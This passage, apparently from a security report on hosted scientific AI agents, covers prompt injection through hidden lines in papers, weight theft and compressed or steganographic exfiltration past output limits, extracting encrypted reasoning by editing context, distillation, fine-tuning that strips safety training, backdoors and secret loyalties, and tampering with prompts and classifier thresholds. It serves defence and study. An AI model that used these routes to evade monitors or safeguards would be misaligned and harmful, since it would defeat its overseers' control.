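AEGIS also can't act on anything that the profile permits, and it acts only after the first forbidden action. It suits organizations that control both how jobs start and the machines they run on. A university could use something similar for an application like Claude Science, which runs on the laboratory's own cluster, but not for tools that run on the provider's servers.

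### Data that has to stay where it is

For some data, even a brief leak is unacceptable. Suppose the vaccine group wants to know whether people with a certain gene variant respond poorly to an existing vaccine, and a hospital has the records. If the group's agent can read those records, a successful prompt injection could leak them before any monitor reacts.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the outside agent away from the data altogether. The group's agent would send the hospital a specific request and its credentials. The hospital would check the request against uses it had already approved, with a human reviewer if necessary. One of the hospital's own certified agents would then run the analysis in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that shields data from the rest of the machine. The hospital's agent would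 have only the permissions needed for that request and would shut down afterwards. The hospital would review the result before releasing it, and might add statistical noise to stop anyone working out an individual patient's details.

A hijacked agent at the university would then have no patient records to leak. It could still try to pass hidden instructions to the hospital's agent inside the request, which is a good reason to use a fixed form instead of free text. This arrangement is less flexible, because the group has to know its question in advance and can't browse the records for unexpected patterns. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose it but haven't tested it.

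### The permissions for one protein-design job

The example laboratory needs most of these limits for a fairly ordinary project. The postdoc wants the agent to read the group's earlier results, design 200 versions of a viral surface protein, predict their structures and choose the best ten. It should then prepare a DNA order and, once the proteins are made, test how well they withstand heat. The delays in the table are rough guesses for a small university group.

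| What the agent may do | Harm that the limit prevents | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read one project folder | Leaks from colleagues' other projects | A few minutes whenever the job needs another folder |
| Write to one results folder | Overwritten or deleted data | A few minutes to move the finished files |
| Contact the model, one protein database and the prediction program | Sending files to an unknown address | Up to a working day to approve another service |
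| Run up to 300 predictions in two days | Runaway computing bills, long use of a stolen token | A restart if the job takes longer than planned |
| Draft a DNA order but not send it | An unwanted or altered order | Up to half a day for a second person to check it |
| Heat samples to between 20 and 95 °C while holding the instrument's lock, under a new two-day permission | Damaged equipment, interference with a colleague's run | A wait until the instrument is free |

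The hidden line in the supplement can now do much less harm. The agent can't send the folder to an unknown address, and it never had access to the group's other projects. But the network limit won't stop the agent from following a hidden instruction to put the new sequences into a database search, because the database is on the approved list. The search tool could accept only the database's own entry numbers, but that would block comparisons of new designs with known proteins, which are a normal part of the work. The group could instead keep a local copy of the database, which requires storage space and regular updates.

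None of the limits would stop the agent from following an instruction to rank the least stable designs first. It would read the right folder, run the right program and produce a plausible list. The group might then lose weeks making poor proteins. The postdoc could catch this by running the ranking program herself on the saved predictions, which might take ten minutes.

Human approval works best for a few important steps. If the researcher had to approve all 200 predictions at 30 seconds each, she would spend 100 minutes on them and would probably stop reading long before the end. Checking ten DNA sequences before ordering them is more manageable, and a half-day wait for her approval matters little when the DNA company needs several days to make them.

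The network limit is likely to cause the most frustration. If the agent finds on Friday evening that it needs another database, the job may have to wait until Monday. The group could avoid many of these delays by agreeing in advance on a list of public databases that any of its agents may read.

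## How are model weights protected from theft?

The limits on the postdoc's agent run on machines that the university or the provider controls, so they do not apply to a stolen copy of the weights. A thief can also retrain the copy to refuse less. To run it, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the thief needs only enough computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The weights themselves may reveal the architecture. RAND put the running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

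The provider also has no way to take back a stolen copy of the weights. A stolen credential is much easier to deal with, as an incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes how contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave them access to models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This is probably the vendor incident that Bloomberg reported at the time. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out, and the contractors never reached the weights. If they had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the copy.

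RAND, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from the same RAND report. The report draws on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should stop attackers up to OC3.

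| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Access logs, multi-factor authentication, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees (OC3) | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
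| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year (OC4) | Output limits built into hardware, protected processors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The specialists largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

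RAND also warns against treating the levels as a score in which strength in one area offsets weakness in another. A provider might guard its main servers well and still lose the model through a forgotten copy on a test machine. The scale also does not specify which models need which level. The level a protein-design model needs depends on how much harm a thief could do with it and which attackers would want it. SL3 might be enough against a criminal group hoping to sell the weights, but not against a state weapons programme.

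### Where the companies stand

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The scope had changed little by August 2026. The company's risk report covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic believes that no developer of frontier models can yet stop those attackers.

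This is close to SL3, though RAND's version of that level includes insiders. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in 2026, reports that the company's security must now cover insider threats. It adds that Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to SL4. The policy and the risk report may use "insider" differently, since an ordinary employee with a grievance is easier to stop than one with deep technical access and a foreign agency's help. Either way, Anthropic recommends stronger protection for the industry than it claims to have achieved.

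Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's risk report lists ten controls on weights, but the company removed its caveats on six from the public version without saying which six. That is reasonable if the caveats would help an attacker, but customers can't tell which controls have known gaps. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an opinion article, puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker cautions that nobody has publicly stated which level the companies have reached. SL3 is therefore an informed estimate, and the example laboratory should treat a provider's claim to have reached it as unaudited unless the provider can show otherwise.

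In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It recently added goals for the physical security of its datacentres, which matter more as it builds its own. But the company expects protection to get harder because new computing capacity comes from suppliers with uneven security, and attackers' AI tools are improving faster than defences. Closing other routes to a model's abilities, for instance by vetting customers more strictly, also makes the weights more attractive to steal.

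### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest measure is to keep few copies, because every server, backup and test machine that holds the weights needs its own protection. RAND considers centralising the weights a precondition for many other controls. The FAR.AI speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, although this is becoming less common.

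RAND's specialists disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests reducing the conflict by giving most staff a narrow software interface that lets them run the model or measure its behaviour but has no command for copying the weights, since few of them need to read the whole file.

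Two-person approval then protects the remaining access. An engineer who wants to move the weights must get a colleague to confirm the request, so a thief has to corrupt or impersonate two people. This works better when fewer people have access, because cutting the number of authorised people from 1,000 to 30 cuts the number of possible pairs from 499,500 to 435. The second person also has to understand the request, and no single administrator should be able to switch off the approval requirement.

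Several of Anthropic's other controls make a stolen staff account less useful. If an attacker takes over an engineer's laptop, binary allowlisting, which permits only approved programs to run, should block the attacker's own software. Privileged cloud accounts require a fresh sign-in every hour, and the system rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations. Each control can fail, but the attacker has to get past all of them before anyone notices.

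### Limits on outgoing data

The enormous file size of a large model helps protect it from theft. Anthropic's controls include a limit on how fast data can leave the secure environment that holds the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, explains the principle. If only 10 gigabytes leave a datacentre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used.

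A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte (eight bits), takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second takes about 22 hours, so an attacker who starts on Friday evening could finish before anyone returns to work on Monday. At 1 megabit a second, the same copy takes about 93 days.

These figures assume that the thief needs the whole file, sends it over one connection, uses the full allowance without interruption and does not compress it. Compression is the most worrying exception. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it could shorten a theft from months to days. A thief can accept a degraded copy and repair it later with further training, which a company serving customers would not normally do.

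Brown and colleagues compressed a small model of 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, and after retraining it lost only 1.6% on a general-knowledge test. They describe this as 16-fold compression. The example file already uses only eight bits per weight, so the same treatment would shrink it about sevenfold. They extrapolated their higher figures, of 100-fold and more, from how closely compressed weights matched the originals in larger models. They have not shown that a frontier model would still work well after such compression.

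| The trillion-weight file | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight, one connection | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Two bytes per weight, one connection | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, one connection | 3.2 hours | 13 days |
| One byte per weight, ten connections | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Compressed, ten connections | 19 minutes | 32 hours |

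The last two rows show why a separate limit on each connection is not enough. If a thief controls ten servers that each have their own limit, each server can send a tenth of the file. The provider has to limit the total data leaving every place that holds a copy. It also has to stop people from carrying out storage drives, because network limits don't prevent that.

The longer it takes to copy the weights, the more time the provider has to detect the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1%, the provider has about a 61% chance of catching a 93-day copy before it finishes, but only about a 12% chance of catching a 13-day copy. Real detection is less regular, because a monitoring system that misses the traffic on the first day may miss it for the same reason on every later day.

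The limit must also be high enough to serve customers. One megabit a second carries roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second, enough for about 500 people who each receive 40 words a second. That limit would barely affect the example laboratory, whose 200 protein designs, at 500 amino acids each, would take less than a second to send. A provider with millions of users needs much more total capacity, and images or video need even more. RAND's specialists disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and little burden to legitimate users, while others called them ineffective and seriously harmful to the service.

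Providers can make weights harder to steal by limiting the data that leaves their systems. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends a hardware limit on outgoing data that holds even when nobody detects the theft, and suggests removing the model's internal reasoning from answers before they leave the protected area. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a more radical arrangement, in which the most capable model stays behind a very tight limit and answers only short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply. Customers would get somewhat lower-quality answers, but a thief would have a much narrower channel for copying out the weights.

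### Data hidden in ordinary answers

Even a strict limit on outgoing data has to let answers through, and an intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in them. Inference verification is meant to detect this by checking that an answer came from the model. A language model chooses each word partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. A second machine with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and flag answers that differ too much from its own result.

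The check has to tolerate small differences between machines, and an attacker may be able to hide data within that tolerance. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a method that updates the evidence after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level. In tests on four models, the method quickly detected every attack that ignored the seed. Within the test's 250 responses, it missed some attacks that took account of the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

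At 0.03 bits per token, sending the example file would take about 270 trillion tokens, so stealing a whole model this way would be very slow. But sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, which a busy agent could produce in one session. If that key decrypts a copy of the weights stored somewhere less secure, the thief may not need to send the file through the monitored route.

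*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining verification with output limits and identity checks. It also proposes that every message leaving the server should match an incoming request, so that an intruder on the server can't send data without one. The intruder would then need accounts that send requests from outside, which the provider could investigate.

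By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all the token traffic between its internal systems, which caught one harmless error. The prototype is good evidence that such checks can run at scale, but Anthropic has not reported how much hidden data they would miss.

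### Isolated networks and protected hardware

Keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection removes most remote attacks. This is difficult for a hosted agent because requests have to get in and answers have to get out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes dividing a datacentre into separate zones joined by data diodes, devices whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. Requests could enter through one diode and answers could leave through another, with strict rules on what may pass. The drawbacks would include limited connectivity and software that operators cannot easily change.

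A scientific service may find the limits of an isolated network hard to accept. A protein-design agent that has to call new databases and tools would need to run most of its harness outside the isolated zone and send only text to the model inside. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October, it reported that it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security practices and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Its tests focused on lost productivity, and it gave less attention to physical security of the same standard.

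Encryption protects a file on disk, but a processor normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. An intruder with control of the server could copy them at that point. Confidential computing, or hardware-protected computing, addresses this by running the model in a secure enclave, like the one proposed for the hospital's records. A typical system works in four steps:

1. The server starts with the weights still encrypted.
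2. Its processor measures the software it has loaded and signs a report of the result, which is the attestation described earlier.
3. A separate key service compares the report with a list of approved software and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside the enclave, where even the server's administrator should be unable to read them.

RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, although in mid-2024 they considered it too immature for production. It does not protect the weights if the approved software has a flaw that lets an intruder extract them, or if someone corrupts the key service. RAND also lists attacks on the hardware itself, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or electrical emissions. The provider therefore still needs guards and locked rooms.

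### Weights on a customer's own machines

Some customers cannot send their data to an outside service. A national laboratory that does classified or hazardous research, for example, might ask the provider to install the weights on the laboratory's own computers. RAND treats such an installation as a separate environment to protect, because another organisation runs the model independently.

If a laboratory holds its own copy of the weights, the provider's copies remain, so a thief can choose between two targets. The laboratory may be much safer than the provider if it is used to guarding secrets, but its security does not protect the provider's copies. If each organisation had a 5% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one loss would be nearly 10%. The risks are unlikely to be fully independent if both organisations use the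 same hardware and software.

Isolating a laboratory's network can prevent many remote attacks, but it also stops the provider from watching for misuse or cutting off an account, so someone at the laboratory has to do both. The laboratory and the provider also have to agree on who installs updates, who investigates alarms, and whether the provider may inspect logs that contain the laboratory's research.

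Confidential computing could let the laboratory run the model without being able to read the weights. The provider would hold the decryption key, release it only to approved machines, and could refuse to release it again if the agreement ended. But the laboratory's staff would have physical access to the hardware for years, giving a dishonest employee far more opportunity than an outsider to steal the weights. The provider's key service also needs some connection to the laboratory, so a completely isolated site would have to keep the key itself. For a small group like the example laboratory, a hosted service is almost certainly safer for the weights, though it means trusting the provider with unpublished sequences.

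### Copying a model through its answers

All these measures protect the file, but someone can copy a model without it by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Developers use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled by outsiders usually perform significantly worse than the original, so distillation is a less effective way to copy a model than stealing it. But the new model belongs to whoever trained it and may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

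Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which a busy research group could easily reach. A limit on each account would therefore catch little of this without also restricting legitimate customers, so the provider has to look for patterns across accounts. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and the company competes with all three developers.

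People trying to copy a model especially want its reasoning, because it shows how the model reached an answer. Anthropic's service returns this reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could edit the part of the conversation that came before a block and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning inside. The service now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these differ, the service returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this option, removes the block.

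The restriction was introduced with Fable 5.1, where it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account that uses the API. Those two models also ignore thinking blocks from unlinked accounts, which makes it harder to move collected conversations to a new account after a ban.

Some honest customers have to change their software. If the example laboratory wrote a harness that shortens old messages to save space, the next request may fail. Adding a database to the tool list halfway through a job could cause the same problem. Anthropic offers approved ways to do both, but they are still in testing. Removing the affected reasoning blocks also keeps the job running, but the model no longer sees its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens.

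Copiers can still train on the visible answers, so Anthropic also summarises Claude's reasoning and has a smaller model shorten much of the text that Claude writes between tool calls. It tested these defences by training other models on the resulting transcripts. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, those models gained clearly less in agentic coding and cybersecurity, but the biology results were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. The biology result is the most worrying for providers of scientific agents, because biological abilities are the ones they most need to control.

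### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show compliance by following the Act's code of practice, which is voluntary, or by other means. Those who sign the code must set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also report serious security breaches, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning about them.

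The code's baseline is thus closer to SL3 than to SL5, and it leaves each developer considerable freedom. METR (2025) published an example of a developer's safety and security framework, based mainly on the code. It includes placeholder sections that two companies could complete quite differently.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification, but it sets no minimum level of security. Its definition of a reportable incident includes theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

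When a company publishes a description of its security, regulators and customers can hold the company to it, but someone still has to check whether it is true. In a study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, RAND identifies verification and enforcement as essential, along with clear requirements and a capable authority. An inspector could ask for a list of every copy of the weights, then search the network for copies missing from the list. The inspection would be useful even if the list were not made public.

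## How are the weights and settings protected from unauthorised changes?

A thief who copies the weights has to move a very large file and find computers to run it on. Someone who alters the service has neither problem, because the provider's own servers run the altered version. The example laboratory would see the usual sign-in page and get plausible answers. But if the change made the biology classifier flag fewer requests, the model would have weaker safeguards even though the vetting, passkeys and access tiers still worked normally.

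*AI Integrity*, Banerjee's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the integrity of AI systems, meaning their freedom from unauthorised changes, gets too little attention. RAND's work on weight theft has drawn some attention to keeping weights secret, and market pressure already gives companies a reason to keep their services running. Few cases of deliberate tampering are public, but that is weak reassurance. The report notes that victims are reluctant to publicise sabotage and that the most successful operations never become known.

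### Two changes to Grok

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. According to Newsday (2025), Grok then answered unrelated questions, including some about baseball and video games, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised edit directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company mentioned only the prompt, so the weights were presumably unchanged.

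xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and the employee went around it. Something similar had happened in February, when an employee instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. A review that staff can skip catches honest mistakes but does little about someone who doesn't want a review.

According to IT-Online, xAI said it would add checks to stop employees from changing Grok's system prompt without review, publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. The new checks address the cause, and the team might shorten the next incident. Publishing the prompts helps only if the published text matches what the servers are running, and two months later it apparently didn't.

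In July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to another part of the code had restored deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Willison (2025), a developer who writes about language models, noticed that some of the wording xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. He recommended that xAI automatically update the public copy whenever it deployed a new prompt.

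People noticed both changes quickly because Grok posts in public and the results were bizarre. Golbeck thought that whoever made the May edit had made a mistake that caused the answer to come up much more often than intended. A change that affected only questions about one family of viruses, in private sessions with a few laboratories, could go unnoticed for far longer.

### Other routes to the weights and settings

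An intruder who takes over an employee's account can make the same kind of edit. Someone without an account at the provider can also change what a server runs by tampering with the place where the server gets its files.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes a weakness in KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models. Each new server usually downloads the weights from online storage when it starts. The address can point to different files at different times, and the server doesn't check that it has received the intended ones. An attacker who controls the storage or can redirect the address can therefore supply different weights, and the server will use them to answer requests. The largest AI companies may have their own systems for this, but a university or small provider could easily be using KServe unmodified.

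**Training data.** An attacker can also act before the weights exist, by slipping examples into the training data that give the model a backdoor. *AI Integrity* describes basic backdoors as already feasible but argues that current models lack the awareness and skill for a "sophisticated secret loyalty", in which a model works for an attacker across many situations without a trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* expresses somewhat more concern. It reports that people can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available models, and that these go undetected in audits where the auditor can only ask questions and read the answers.

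The two positions are compatible if the demonstrations are much cruder than the loyalty IAPS has in mind. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also holds that such attacks could become catastrophic only with much more capable AI. In the meantime, a research service has a smaller problem. A backdoor that slightly worsened designs for one vaccine target could waste a year of the example laboratory's work.

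**Fine-tuning.** Some providers let customers continue a model's training on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. The laboratory might use it to teach the model how its stability tests usually turn out. The customer never sees the weights, but fine-tuning changes them and can affect more of the model's behaviour than the customer intended. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that ordinary, harmless examples could weaken refusals somewhat.

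Providers can screen a fine-tuning job before and after it runs. When OpenAI introduced fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, it passed customers' examples through its moderation software and a filter based on GPT-4. Its developer documentation has since described testing the finished model in several safety categories and blocking it if too many answers fail. Screening the examples can't catch every problem because even harmless ones can make a model less safe, so the test afterwards matters more. For a scientific agent, that test should include dual-use biology questions as well as the usual ones about violence or self-harm.

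A separate classifier is a useful backstop. Fine-tuning can weaken the main model's refusals, but it doesn't change the classifier unless the customer can train that too.

**Hardware faults.** Computers store numbers as bits, and a fault or stray radiation occasionally flips a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back. Attackers can sometimes cause flips deliberately. Most flips in a model's weights would have no visible effect, but a few could matter a great deal. In the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, flipping one particular bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If that number were the classifier's threshold, no score could reach it, and the classifier would stop flagging anything. Servers generally use error-correcting memory, which repairs a single flipped bit in a block, so such accidents should be rare.

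Many agents keep notes between sessions and load "skills", files of instructions for particular kinds of work. If the postdoc's agent reads a hidden instruction in a paper and copies it into its notes, the instruction outlasts the session and may affect a project she starts months later. Skills change seldom enough for someone to approve each version, but notes change every day, so there is no approved version to compare them with. Keeping separate notes for each project, recording where each note came from and letting the researcher delete notes all help.

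### From fingerprints to a signed manifest

The main defence against most of these changes is to keep a list of exactly what the service should be running and have every server check itself against that list. The first step is to compute a fingerprint of each file using SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number.

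*Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for running models on local computers, gives a typical check. If *a* is the file, and the list records its length *b* and its fingerprint *h*, the program runs the model only when

length(*a*) = *b* and SHA-256(*a*) = *h*.

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace its fingerprint on the list. The provider therefore signs the whole list with a private key, creating a signed manifest. Servers use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the list since.

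The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature over a list of every file and its fingerprint, which can include weights, configuration files and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model. They can sign with their own key, a company certificate, or Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to the signer's login identity so they don't have to guard a long-term key.

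IBM signs models in its Granite family this way and tells users how to confirm that the signature is IBM's. Kliukovkin writes that NVIDIA signs models in its catalogue, but that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. A signature protects a service only if someone checks it, so the number of signed models is weak evidence of how many services are protected.

Providers also have to decide what goes on the list. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, points out that a model file can stay identical while the software around it changes. Her tool therefore records the versions of important software packages as well as the model's fingerprint. In Grok's July fault, for example, a fingerprint of the main prompt file alone might still have matched if the old instructions came from code elsewhere in the system, as xAI's account suggests.

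For the hosted protein-design agent, the manifest might look like this:

| What the manifest covers | A change it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Weights of the main model and the fallback model | Retraining that weakens refusals |
| System prompt, and the code that assembles it | An added instruction, or an old one that returns |
| Tool list and permissions | A DNA order that no longer needs approval |
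| Classifier version and thresholds | A higher score needed to flag a request |
| Routing rules | Flagged requests that go to the stronger model |
| Software packages and skills | A package that a supplier's attacker has altered |
| Version number and intended use | An old or experimental setup on a public server |

The OpenSSF format lists files, so a provider that keeps its thresholds in a live database would have to write them to a file for each release and stop servers from reading later changes in the database. This makes small adjustments slower, which is partly intended.

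### Who can approve a new manifest?

A dishonest employee who can use the signing key without anyone else's approval can produce a valid manifest for any change, so the key should be kept in a dedicated system that signs only after two people have approved the same version. Servers would then reject an edit like the one the xAI employee made in May 2025, however urgent or well meant it was. Anyone who can change this rule or the list of approvers needs the same supervision.

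In May 2025, Anthropic named change-management protocols and two-party authorisation among its security measures. Approving a configuration change is harder in one respect than approving a copy of the weights, because changing 0.50 to 0.95 in a settings file looks like routine maintenance, while a request to copy a huge file to a new machine looks unusual. The second approver needs to see the effect of the change as well as the edited line, for instance by comparing how the system handles the same thousand test requests under the old and new settings.

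Requiring two approvals can also be too slow in an emergency. If the provider discovers at night that people are getting around its classifier, it may want to tighten the threshold within minutes. It could sign a stricter manifest in advance and let one person on duty switch to it. That person could tighten the threshold alone but would still need a colleague's approval to relax it.

### Checking at loading

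Kliukovkin has proposed a checking system for KServe, which KServe's developers were still reviewing when he published in July 2026. Before the model starts, the part of KServe that downloads the weights would check them against an expected fingerprint, a signature or both. The server would not start if a check failed, the signature was missing or the checking program crashed. A missing signature counts as a failure because an attacker who controls the storage could delete it.

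The proposal includes a more lenient setting that reports the problem but still starts the server. Kliukovkin treats this as a temporary aid for operators moving to the new system and says it does not guarantee integrity. A warning about a biology classifier might go unread over a weekend while the altered server answered thousands of requests.

Refusing to start lets an attacker cause an outage, since damaging one file is enough to stop new servers from loading. Kliukovkin accepts this risk, and that seems the right choice for a service with dual-use abilities. Servers already running would continue to work, so the example laboratory might notice only slower answers.

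The check adds little time if the provider calculates the fingerprint during the download. Kliukovkin measured a 37-minute download of a 140-gigabyte file, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Calculating the fingerprint as the data arrived changed the download time by less than 0.1%, whereas reading the whole file again afterwards added about 20 minutes. He didn't measure the signature check, but the time it takes doesn't depend on the size of the model.

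A valid signature can also belong to an outdated version. If the provider signed a manifest in March and fixed a weakness in June, an attacker could restore the March files, and their signature would still be valid. Kliukovkin recommends that servers check the model's name and version as well as who signed it, but lists how to enforce freshness as an open question. One answer is for each server to store a minimum version number that only the signing system can raise.

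Experimental setups need similar care, because providers have legitimate reasons to approve weak safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models in the break-ins it reports, and Mythos 5 in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, were intentionally running without cyber safeguards for evaluation. A manifest for such a test would carry a genuine signature, so it should also be marked as for testing, and public servers should reject any manifest with that mark.

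### Evidence from the running server

All of this relies on the server to run the check. Someone with enough control over the machine could remove the check and make the server report success anyway. Attestation makes this harder because the processor signs the evidence with a key built into the hardware, and another computer, the verifier, checks the signed evidence.

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes a version of this for containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. The signed report has a separate field for the fingerprint of a policy that lists the permitted containers. A provider could use the same field for its manifest. The verifier would then make three comparisons:

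1. The fingerprint of the loading software matches the approved one, so the check is still in place.
2. The fingerprint in the separate field matches the current manifest.
3. The manifest lists the weights, prompt and thresholds that the provider approved.

If the weights arrive encrypted, as they do with the protected hardware used to prevent copying, the key service can withhold the key until it has all three. A server with an altered loading program then doesn't receive the key and can't run the model.

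Attestation is less informative for customers. The example laboratory could learn the fingerprint of what a server is running, but it cannot calculate that fingerprint itself because it has no copy of the provider's files. Imamura cites Sadeghi and Stüble's 2004 point that a program's fingerprint identifies it but does not guarantee how it behaves. The laboratory has to take the provider's word that the fingerprint belongs to a model with working safeguards.

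Imamura proposes running an audit inside protected hardware and having the hardware sign the result together with the fingerprint of whatever it audited. The customer could then confirm that this exact software passed a named test without seeing the software. His prototype ran an existing security checker on Python code, and he notes that fewer kinds of audit are available for things not built from source code, which would include weights. A provider could also run many audits and show customers only the favourable results, so customers should say in advance which audit they want.

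Without such evidence, a customer can tell little about what the provider is running. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes that a provider could make without changing the model's name, including a smaller model, a cheaper system prompt and a shorter reasoning budget. If the provider makes such a change in only a small share of requests, the customer can't detect it from the visible text. The paper proposes that the provider send a mathematical proof with each answer. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the weights or the hidden prompt.

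### A fingerprint in every session record

The provider should also store the manifest's fingerprint with each session. If it later learns that version 212 had a faulty threshold, it can list every session that used it and review those first. The laboratory can also check whether two sets of protein designs came from the same configuration. If they didn't, a difference between them may have nothing to do with the biology.

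*AEX* (2026) proposes a standard way to attach signed records to model APIs. Each record ties a request to its answer and includes a fingerprint of an earlier record, so removing one from the middle breaks the chain. Such records would be most useful to customers who buy through an intermediary. *AEX* cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services claiming to match official models, and 187 research papers in which they appear. A signed record stops a provider or reseller from quietly rewriting its contents afterwards, but it can't prove that those contents are true.

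### What happens when someone changes one threshold?

Suppose the hosted agent's classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the service sends anything scoring 0.50 or more to a weaker model. A request about growing a dangerous virus scores 0.80. Someone wants the stronger model to answer it, so they raise the threshold to 0.95.

The most direct way to make an unauthorised change is to edit the settings file in storage. The next server to start downloads the file and calculates its fingerprint. Because the fingerprint doesn't match the one in the manifest, the server refuses to start and alerts the provider's security team. A different step has to catch methods that get past this check.

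| How the threshold changes | What catches it |
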